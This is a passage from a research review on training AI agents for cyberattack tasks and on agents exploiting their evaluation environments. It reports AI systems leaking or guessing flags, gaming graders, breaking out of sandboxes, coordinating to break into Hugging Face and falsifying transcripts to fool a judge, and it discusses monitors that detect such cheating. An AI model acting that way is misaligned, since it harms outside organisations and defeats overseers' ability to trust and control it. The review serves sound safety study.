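Several limits make the result hard to generalise. The students ran each configuration once, with one random seed, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. Fragile infrastructure also kept attempts short, and the two published examples ended after 11 and 13 steps. The counts come from the training run itself, which used only one network. The trained attacker also faced a different opponent than the baseline attacker did, because the defender was learning too. The share of the defender's commands that ran properly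 rose from 51% to 76%, but within an attempt the defender tended to repeat one reliable fix. In one example, it kept deleting vulnerable web pages while the attacker logged in with a stolen password.

### Trident against learned defenders

In *TRIDENT*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) attacked defenders already trained with reinforcement learning. They ran the tests in CAGE 4, which simulates a military network that several agents defend together, and CyberWheel, which simulates a company network with decoy machines.

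Trident uses three language models. A summarizer condenses the log of an earlier attack, a planner writes a strategy, and a coder turns the strategy into a program that acts as the attacker for a whole episode. Masukawa and colleagues trained the planner, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on groups of eight strategies and only prompted the other two models.

The planner makes one decision per episode, a set-up known as a contextual bandit. An episode in CAGE 4 lasts 500 steps, but because the planner decides only once, training with GRPO doesn't require working out which steps earned the reward. However, the planner can't revise its decision during the episode, so the program must already contain a response to whatever the defender does.

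Leaving out a small efficiency bonus and upper and lower limits, the reward for a program that runs is

R = Σ qₑnₑ − Σ sₑnₑ

The first sum covers milestones such as gaining higher privileges, and the second covers mistakes such as failed exploits. Each event e counts as many times as it occurs (nₑ), with a weight of qₑ or sₑ. An attacker can therefore earn the reward for the same milestone more than once, unlike on the Stanford ladder. Repeat rewards make sense against a defender that keeps restoring machines, but they could also favour repeated attacks on one easy target. The final tests avoid that problem by measuring the defender's own reward.

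Lower numbers in the table are worse for the defender. The first four defenders are from CAGE 4. The PPO attacker is a small non-language model, trained separately against each defender.

| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 |
| Hierarchical team (HMARL3) | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 |
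| Hierarchical team (HMARL4) | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 |
| Decentralised team | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 |

Training helped against every defender. The headline result is an average loss of 628% across the four CAGE 4 defenders, but this exaggerates the scale because it averages four percentages, some of them calculated from small starting values. Averaging the rewards first gives a fall from −362 to −1,723, or 376%. The untrained planner had already lowered the average to −808, so training accounts for about two thirds of the fall. That share may be slightly too low, because the untrained planner's scores exclude programs that failed to run, while the trained planner's scores include them.

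Masukawa and colleagues also write that their 7-billion-parameter planner surpasses frontier-scale models. They compared it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using prompts they had developed for the smaller model.

In CyberWheel, the PPO attacker did slightly better than the trained planner, so a language model was not necessary there. The defender's reward in this simulator also depends on attackers falling for decoys. An attacker could lower that reward just by avoiding the decoys, and one of Trident's programs did learn to abandon suspicious machines. Counting the real servers each attacker damaged would measure success more clearly.

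Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner for each defender and tested each planner on new random variations of the same simulation. The results show that a small model can learn to exploit weaknesses in fixed defenders. The researchers could test a planner on a defender it wasn't trained against to see whether it learned anything more general.

### Practice and prior knowledge

Attackers trained only by reinforcement learning and language models that rely on prior knowledge fail at different points. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) compares them in the same two simulators. On CAGE 4 and a 100-machine CyberWheel network, the reinforcement-learning attackers got from first access to root and from root to disrupting machines. On CAGE 4, the language models could gain root but rarely used it to disrupt machines, and one of them, gpt-oss, did so only 2% of the time.

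On a CyberWheel network of 1,010 machines, the trained attacker reliably took over its entry machine but gained root in at most 3.5% of episodes and disrupted nothing. The language models gpt-oss and Foundation-Sec gained root in 44.5% and 91.0% of episodes, respectively. The trained attacker had failed to learn a step that the language models knew from earlier training. The difficulty of navigating a large network does not explain this failure, because gaining root involved only a machine that the attacker already controlled. A language model trained by practice might combine both strengths, but Trident is only a partial test of this because its planner never chooses individual actions.

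### Generated networks in Worlds

Training on one network risks narrow learning. A generator could supply variety, as the generators from TU Wien did for single hosts. Dreadnode's *Worlds* documents a commercial tool that generates synthetic networks based on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. The user chooses a size and a random seed, and Dreadnode's *Manifests* describes the output as a graph linking machines, accounts, groups and credentials. The tool seems closer to simulation than to emulation, since the documentation describes a graph and a set of commands.

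A sampling algorithm can trace an attack path through the graph, or an agent can attempt the attack. Worlds stores the trajectories, which users can replay or convert into training data. According to Dreadnode's *Training integration*, users can use the data for supervised fine-tuning or for offline reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from recorded attempts. By default, the offline method assigns the result of the whole attempt to every step, so it is as imprecise as GRPO on long attacks.

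For online training, Worlds can add shaped rewards as the agent works. The defaults include +1.00 for final success, +0.35 for gaining higher privileges and −1.00 for ending in an error. Other rewards cover finding machines or credentials, producing some reasoning, and getting any output from a tool. Worlds detects several of these achievements by matching patterns in the output, which is weaker evidence than recovering a secret flag. If the reward for higher privileges can repeat, three outputs that merely look right would earn 1.05, more than the reward for completing the attack. Worlds also has a preset that rewards only the goal.

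The documentation describes all of these features but does not include scores from before and after training, so it does not show that models improve in Worlds or that any improvement carries over to real networks.

### From single challenges to whole networks

Hackphyr, the Stanford attacker and Trident all learned from network tasks. As of December 2026, no known public study tests whether training a language model on single capture-the-flag challenges makes it better at attacking a full network, though this is plausible.

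Pentest-R1 provides the closest evidence. After practice on live CTF challenges alone, its agent solved two more tasks on AutoPenBench, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The agent also did not have to move from one compromised machine to another.

Results from prompted models suggest that solving standalone challenges and attacking networks are different skills. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that leading models had passed 80% on Cybench by April 2026. Their own attacker captured 52% of the flags on a 15-machine practice network, and 67 of 164 (41%) across eight networks in another suite. The networks may have been harder than the Cybench challenges, and the eight-network suite had a 60-minute limit, so the gap does not measure how much skill carried over.

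Some benefits of CTF training probably carry over to network attacks. Cyber-Zero's student models got stuck in loops less often after training, and loops were one of Hackphyr's main problems. But improving one stage of an attack has a limited effect on the whole. If an attack has five stages and each works 80% of the time, the full attack succeeds 33% of the time. Making one stage fully reliable, as training on privilege escalation might, raises this only to 41%.

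A direct test would train one copy of a model on single capture-the-flag challenges and another on generated networks, with the same computing budget. Both copies and the original model would then attack networks that none of them had seen, using the same harness. Recording how far each attempt got would show whether training on single challenges helps an agent discover machines and move between them, or only helps it exploit a machine it has already reached.

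## 2024 to 2026: agents that exploit the environment

A grader that compares two strings can confirm that an agent has the flag, but not how the agent got it. The agent may have exploited the intended weakness, or it may have used an environment exploit, such as reading a copy of the flag that someone left in the wrong file. An environment exploit inflates the score in an evaluation, and in training it earns a reward, which could teach the model to look for such faults.

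### What a correct flag proves

A captured flag is weaker evidence that an agent solved the task as intended when the task is hard. If an agent solves a task as intended in a fraction p of its attempts and captures the flag through an environment exploit in a fraction e, exploits account for e/(p + e) of the captured flags. When e is 1%, that fraction is about 2% if p is 50%, but half if p is 1%. If the task is broken and can't be solved as intended, p is zero and every captured flag comes from an exploit.

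GRPO adds to the problem because it gives a single successful attempt out of eight an advantage of +2.65, regardless of how it succeeded. Discarding groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails doesn't help. On a broken task, the groups that remain are those in which some attempts found an exploit and others did not.

Five kinds of fault can separate the flag from the intended solution.

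| Fault | How an agent gets an unearned success | Does a new flag for each attempt help? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked or guessable flag | Finds it in a stray file, remembers it or guesses it | Yes, if every old copy becomes useless and the agent can't predict the new flag |
| Published solution | Finds a writeup online | It prevents copying the flag, but not the method |
| Broken task | Has no honest way to succeed, so only an exploit can work | No |
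| Reachable grader | Alters the grader, or produces the result it checks for by other means | No |
| Faulty infrastructure | Reaches the flag through the systems that run the test | No |

### A challenge that never started

In September 2024, OpenAI's *o1 system card* described a challenge in which a version of o1-preview without its final safety training had to attack a program in another container. A bug in the testing system had stopped that container from starting. The model searched the network for it and found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the software that managed the containers. It briefly tried to repair the broken container, then started a new copy that printed the flag.

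OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and close to ordinary troubleshooting, and OpenAI's security did not depend on the barrier the model had crossed. But OpenAI noted that the model had responded to an impossible goal by gaining access to more resources. This was a single attempt. When OpenAI later tested the full o1 model, it saw no such behaviour on its cybersecurity tasks, perhaps only because the tests no longer had the same faults.

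Most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found in these tests were milder shortcuts. One challenge was meant to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple one that its writers had overlooked also worked. Such a solution counts in a competition and takes some skill to find. It is misleading only if the evaluator wanted to measure skill with the advanced technique.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a case much like OpenAI's in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. A configuration mistake had made a model's task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

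Every model AISI examined tried to cheat on some of its flag tasks. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. More capable models did not consistently try to cheat more often. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a good deal, although comparing finished models can't show which details.

### Looking up the answer

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation records for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into two types. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic check without doing the intended task.

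On Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding its flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. Agents had also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. All 14 models checked for guessing tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but none guessed correctly.

Agents cheated to get the solution in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records, compared with 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a suite of known software vulnerabilities. Some CVE-Bench tasks ask the agent to use a particular vulnerability to make a server stop responding. Several models overloaded the server instead, and the grader accepted the result. Flags are harder to fake because few actions can produce a long secret string, while many can crash a server. The developers of CVE-Bench later closed such loopholes, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success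 rates fell as a result.

Lookups were far more common when the agent was told to search. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave an existing CTF agent a web search tool and had it start each NYU CTF Bench task with a search, as human competitors often do. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. These percentages are consistent with 68 and 130 successes out of 540, which would be three models on 180 tasks each.

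The agent therefore gained about 62 successes. Lee and colleagues found 71 cheating attempts in its records, 63 of which copied a flag and 8 of which used a writeup. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag. Cheating could account for the whole gain, although some attempts may have failed or involved tasks the agent would have solved anyway.

Lee and colleagues also looked for memorised solutions. When they told two models to use no pre-trained knowledge and to rely on their own reasoning, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They attribute the fall to contamination, but the instruction might also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, so the result is weak evidence of memorisation.

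### Flags captured through a different weakness

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents capture a flag without using the intended solution. Its 898 tasks are based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers a bug and has to turn it into an attack that reads a protected flag. An attempt succeeds only if the agent submits the flag and a second AI agent, the judge, confirms from the trajectory that the attack used the given bug.

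| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended bug | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |

Across all seven models tested, 206 of 575 flags (36%) did not count as successes. Wang and colleagues describe a more common pattern, in which the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the intended bug and switched to it, and a rarer one, in which it decided that the given bug was unusable and searched the program for another.

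These agents still carried out real attacks, which takes more skill than copying a flag from a website. Whether a training run should reward such attacks depends on its purpose. Discarding them would waste good examples if the aim is general skill at finding weaknesses, but if the aim is to test transfer between vulnerability families, accepting them would make it unclear which family the model had practised.

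### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, with some safeguards off to measure the agents' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access. Some of them found faults in a shared service for installing software and used the service to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

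METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

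Both accounts identify impossible tasks as a main trigger. Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every task and had warned that some might have no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

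OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the later stages better, because by then the agents had already discovered how to calculate the flags for their tasks. OpenAI's explanation fits the start of the search, when one agent was seeking access to a dataset of recorded attempts on a related benchmark.

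OpenAI was not running ExploitGym's check on how a flag was obtained, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to examine their trajectories. Many therefore worked on ways to make a capture look legitimate, including falsifying the record of their actions. METR found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. These calls were all small tests.

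OpenAI missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, responders to an alert found agents in an ExploitGym run using the software service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, the day after an alert about activity in OpenAI's systems.

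METR's figures are approximate. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

### Does training strengthen the shortcuts?

These cases all come from evaluations, so they show that shortcuts exist and that agents find them, but not that rewards made the agents more likely to look for them. A model could also learn from human-written text to search for leaked answers, or it could try everything when a task seems impossible.

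OpenAI's review of its own training runs provides more direct evidence. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a fault that gave it access to the original library, copied that library and received a reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface had no such option. It gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

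During one run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often. OpenAI also found that cheating rose over the training runs behind the incident. It concludes that rewards can reinforce this behaviour, and the trend is consistent with that conclusion.

The cause of the trend is unclear because OpenAI reports no comparison run without the loopholes. The model was also becoming more capable, so it might have found more faults even if exploiting them had never earned a reward. The two detailed examples come from software and computer-use tasks rather than hacking exercises. In security training, the round bonus in PrivEsc-LLM's experiments seems to have encouraged hasty attempts, but that shortcut came from the reward formula rather than a fault on the machine.

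Generated hosts would make it fairly easy to run a controlled test of whether training on leaked flags teaches a model to look for them. Researchers could train one copy of a model on hosts where the flag can also be read from an unintended place, and another on the same hosts without the leak. They would then give both copies new hosts with leaks in different places and count how often each searched for them. Training a third copy on the leaky hosts, but rewarding only intended solutions, would show whether checking how the agent got the flag prevents the habit.

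### Fresh flags and working tasks

ExploitGym generated its flags dynamically, but OpenAI's agents could still calculate them because the flags came from a known method and a default starting value. A dynamically generated flag has to depend on a secret that the agent can't find or guess.

Fresh challenges also protect against copied methods. Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to test agents in live competitions, before anyone has published a writeup. Several agents share one team account, and the system forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents barely affect the contest. The success rate was 6.3% in five live competitions and 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, though some of that gap may reflect harder challenges rather than contamination. Challenge generators are more practical for training than live contests, which end within days, because training needs many attempts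 at each challenge.

Removing broken tasks takes away a common reason for agents to cheat. The best way to find these tasks is to run a known solution to each one before training, as Cybench did for every task. Developers can't do this for suites like ExploitGym, where writing a reference solution may take an expert weeks or prove impossible. They can at least inspect any task where the agent first succeeds after a long series of failures, since it may have found a way to cheat.

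### Isolation and its limits

Cutting off the internet prevents most lookups, but the Hugging Face incident shows that one shared service can undo this protection. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, with no direct or indirect route to the internet. Agents also need to be isolated from one another so that one agent's discovery doesn't spread to the rest.

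Human attackers use the web, so strict isolation makes a test less realistic. AISI therefore deliberately allowed internet access in a cyber evaluation in July 2026. Its technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. These actions targeted real people and organisations, but they failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Training needs this realism less, because developers can install the necessary tools and reference material in advance.

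Hamin and Edelman also recommend stating clear rules in the prompt. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the prompt and harness from its public products could cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But instructions don't replace barriers. OpenAI's ExploitGym prompts had already told agents to use only the specified vulnerability, and many looked for ways around that rule.

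### Checking the path

An AI judge that reads the trajectory can reject flags captured in unintended ways. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 trajectories, including 28 in which the agent had exploited an unintended bug. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, while the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two.

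These samples are small, so the false-acceptance rates are uncertain. Two errors in 28 give a rough 95% interval of 2% to 23%, and zero errors in 28 are still compatible with a rate of up to 12%. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's attempts. At that judge's observed error rate, about five of the model's 157 successes would have used a different bug.

That accuracy is good enough for an evaluation, but training is more demanding because the agent could learn to write trajectories that the judge wrongly accepts. A reward that includes a model's judgement is also no longer strictly verifiable. The transcript tampering at OpenAI suggests that agents may also alter the record, so the harness should store it where they can't change it.

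### Reviewing trajectories

Transcript reviewers can look for exploits that no one anticipated. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three AI reviewers receive the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known types of cheating. Each gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average score of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating. CAISI calls its rates lower bounds because the system could have missed some cases.

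Asking the agent is much less reliable. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI relies on an automated monitor and manual review, and warns that both may become less effective as models improve.

A training run produces too many attempts for people to read them all. PrivEsc-LLM's training run, for example, included about 24,000. If 0.3% of attempts successfully exploited the environment, as in CAISI's Cybench records, a random sample of 100 would have a 26% chance of including one, and reviewers would need to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance. They can find exploits faster by reading only the attempts that captured a flag, starting with tasks the model had never solved before.

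## 2026: developers' disclosures, release choices and access limits

Research projects such as CTF-Dojo and PrivEsc-LLM publish their tasks, rewards and training methods. The companies behind the strongest general models publish scores but reveal far less about how those models learned to attack software. These companies must also decide who may use these abilities, much as academic groups must decide whether to release a training environment.

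### What developers say about security training

OpenAI has disclosed that it trained at least two models directly to find software vulnerabilities. In February 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* described the model as the company's first to be "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". In November, *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. Neither announcement specifies the tasks or the reward, so the training could have used flags, crashes, recorded solutions or something else. The report on MiMo-V2.6, a general-purpose model like GPT-5.3-Codex, describes both its bug-triggering tasks and the reward for them.

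Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and says any security skills it has probably come from general improvements. The company gives much the same account of Claude Sonnet 5. This wording rules out dedicated security training, but perhaps not a few security exercises among many programming tasks. Neither statement covers Anthropic's strongest models for security work. Opus 5 is well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting the weaknesses it finds, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost every cyber evaluation.

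It is unclear whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, to find or exploit security weaknesses. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers diverse data and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, but does not mention this kind of training. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find or exploit such weaknesses, so it may well have trained Astra the same way.

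OpenAI says it built simulated security tasks, some based on records of real use, to teach its models to avoid actions that would increase cyber risk. Training in a security environment therefore doesn't have to reward a model for breaking into a system.

### Flags and networks in late 2026

The small models from Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo solved at most 8 of Cybench's 40 tasks in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 100% success rate on single attempts at the 35 tasks that Anthropic could run, according to *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card. OpenAI has retired its internal CTF suite and CVE-Bench because both had become too easy for its models. The 2025 scores are still useful for measuring what training added to a small model, but they are a poor guide to what AI can now do.

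Harder tests still separate the leading models. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship from July 2026. The Sandbox Bench and SRE-Bench results are OpenAI's own, and the SRE-Bench counts are calculated from percentages. An outside evaluator ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the same FrontierCyber counts as OpenAI.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
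|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Recover flags by exploiting mostly unknown flaws | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineer programs, best of four attempts | 180 of 262 | 260 of 262 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Compromise a simulated company network | No successful run | 11 of 11 completed runs |

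Models improved especially fast at attacking whole networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

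The hardest of these is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose last run stopped because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

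These runs show that the models can attack a fairly secure network without human help, but the conditions favoured them. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Active defence could greatly affect the results, as it did for the attacker that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested.

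Irregular also found limits in its tests. Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges, and averaged 52% on tasks that required evading detection. OpenAI's experts saw it get further against a hardened browser and operating system, in tests where it could use up to 64 subagents and work for many hours.

### Why a high score does not reveal the training

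OpenAI's CTF scores show how hard it is to infer a model's training from its results. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI says it trained directly to find vulnerabilities, scored 77.6% in February 2026. If these scores are comparable, almost all of the improvement came before the training that OpenAI disclosed.

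The CTF scores may not be fully comparable, because GPT-5.2-Codex scored only 67.4% in the February results, below the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The test or its settings could have changed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex. It also gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of general command-line work, so better use of the terminal could explain much of its CTF gain.

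A perfect score is even weaker evidence that a model was trained on CTF challenges. Suppose 90% of models with that training would get full marks on a suite, and so would 80% of equally strong models without it. If the probability that a model had the training was 50% beforehand, full marks would raise it to only 53%.

Scores can also rise because a model refuses less often. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer high-risk security requests. It completed 95% of a set of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% even with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. Most of that gap is probably due to what the models and their safeguards allow rather than a difference in skill.

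Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine, but memory may also have helped. On one task it failed to exploit the assigned bug, then recalled a different published vulnerability and used that instead. OpenAI therefore tested it on a new set of 20 vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain that result, but the test doesn't show whether the skill came from security exercises or from general training.

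Studies of small models also leave the source of security skills unclear. Zhuo and colleagues found that open models fine-tuned to fix software bugs did badly on CTF challenges, whereas Anthropic attributes Opus 5's security skills to general gains. Both could be right, because narrow fine-tuning of a small model can damage abilities that broad training of a large one would improve. A developer could separate the causes by training two copies of the same model, one with security tasks and one without, and publishing both scores. The small-model studies come much closer to this, since they usually report scores before and after training in the same harness.

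### Ranges for sale

AI developers can buy cyber ranges as well as build them. SpecterOps, a security company that makes the attack-mapping tool BloodHound, offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and will build others to order. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a datasheet for potential customers, it claims that its ranges are much larger and more complex than traditional CTF challenges. It bases them on attacks its staff have carried out in clients' systems, and each has at least one known route to completion.

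These are the seller's claims, and the datasheet includes no measurements to support them. It includes an endorsement from AISI, which credits SpecterOps with helping to design and build the ranges for its research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps's claim that current models struggle with long chains of attack is already out of date, because both Astra models completed Zero Energy in every finished run.

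SpecterOps markets the ranges for evaluation and does not mention training, but its offer to host many copies at once would also suit online reinforcement learning. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy, the 24,000 attempts in PrivEsc-LLM's training would take about 14.5 years on one copy of a range and just over five days on 1,000 copies. A known route to completion would also help developers reward partial progress, though an agent might learn to follow only that route. Dreadnode already advertises its generated networks for training.

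SpecterOps describes its ranges as neutral between AI vendors. It has had access to OpenAI's cyber models since April 2026 and joined OpenAI's partner programme in June (SpecterOps, 2026). Buyers comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's should know about this commercial relationship, although it is not evidence that the ranges are biased.

### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both let selected users do security work that they block for everyone else. OpenAI says blanket restrictions hinder legitimate work because the same request, such as finding vulnerabilities in some code, can come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to attack it.

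OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot programme in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. The programme now offers a Daybreak Blue level, which also requires individual members to turn on extra account security. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work with Astra to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue members to follow (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

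The published completion rates show how much this access changes.

| Type of request | Sol, standard → Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard → Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Create a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% → 90% | 2.4% → 92% |
| Authorised attack testing | 8% → 66% | 7.4% → 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a weakness is real, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. Astra is almost useless for this work without Daybreak Blue. Even with approval, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced security requests, and OpenAI continues to monitor approved users.

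Anthropic has released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk cyber tasks. Claude Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted, but only a small number of trusted partners can use it, starting with those in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's programme began with chosen partners, while OpenAI's also accepts applications from individuals. Independent testers may find OpenAI's programme easier to join, but OpenAI has many more people to vet as a result.

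Both approaches depend on the company running the model itself, so that it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It can do neither once someone has downloaded a model's weights or a training environment.

### The case for open environments

Zhuo and colleagues argue in Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo that cheap training methods let people build capable security agents without costly proprietary systems. Their best evidence is Cyber-Zero's 37-task gain for Qwen3-32B, which required only public writeups and open models. They released the EnIGMA+ harness, CTF-Dojo's challenge environments and Cyber-Zero's code for simulated sessions. Anyone who can run an open teacher model can use these to produce new trajectories.

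The researchers acknowledge that cheap training could also help attackers. They released the tools anyway, which suggests they expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, but their tests measured CTF performance, not how the tools would affect attackers or defenders.

Other work supports their argument for openness. Testers who have to keep client data in-house need local models such as PrivEsc-LLM. Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. CTF-Dojo's list of challenges is public, so people outside the project could notice its apparent overlap with the test tasks. They cannot check the training tasks for GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-6 Cyber in this way.

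### The case for restricting them

OpenAI argues for restricting access to finished models with advanced security abilities, but its argument does not cover access to training environments. Its best evidence comes from laboratory tests in which Astra attacked real software, supervised by experts who gave it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary account, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

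OpenAI warns that a user could split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them across several accounts. A company can look for such patterns when its model runs on its own service, but not when an attacker runs the model on their own computer.

This argument extends to training environments only if practice in them would give attackers something they can't get from existing models. The evidence for this was weak in 2025. Qwen3-32B solved 7 Cybench tasks after training on CTF-Dojo's data, while DeepSeek-V3-0324, which an attacker could have downloaded instead, solved 11 without any such training.

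That could change as open models improve, because people can reuse an environment with each new model. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier on its cyber evaluations by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap later narrowed. It cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A stronger open model might gain more from an environment like CTF-Dojo, or it might already have most of the skills the challenges train. Training such a model in the environment and then testing it on an unfamiliar cyber range would show how much the training adds.

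Whether access limits are justified probably also depends on the environment. CTF-Dojo consists of old competition challenges that were already public, so restricting it would achieve little. A generator of realistic company networks that rewards agents for evading defenders would be closer to what criminals need, so limiting it to verified users would be easier to justify.

Developers also have reason for caution because training itself can be unsafe, even when users mean no harm. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It later tested models on ExploitGym's hardest tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.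 Anthropic has added to its pre-release tests a broken CTF challenge that has no permitted solution.

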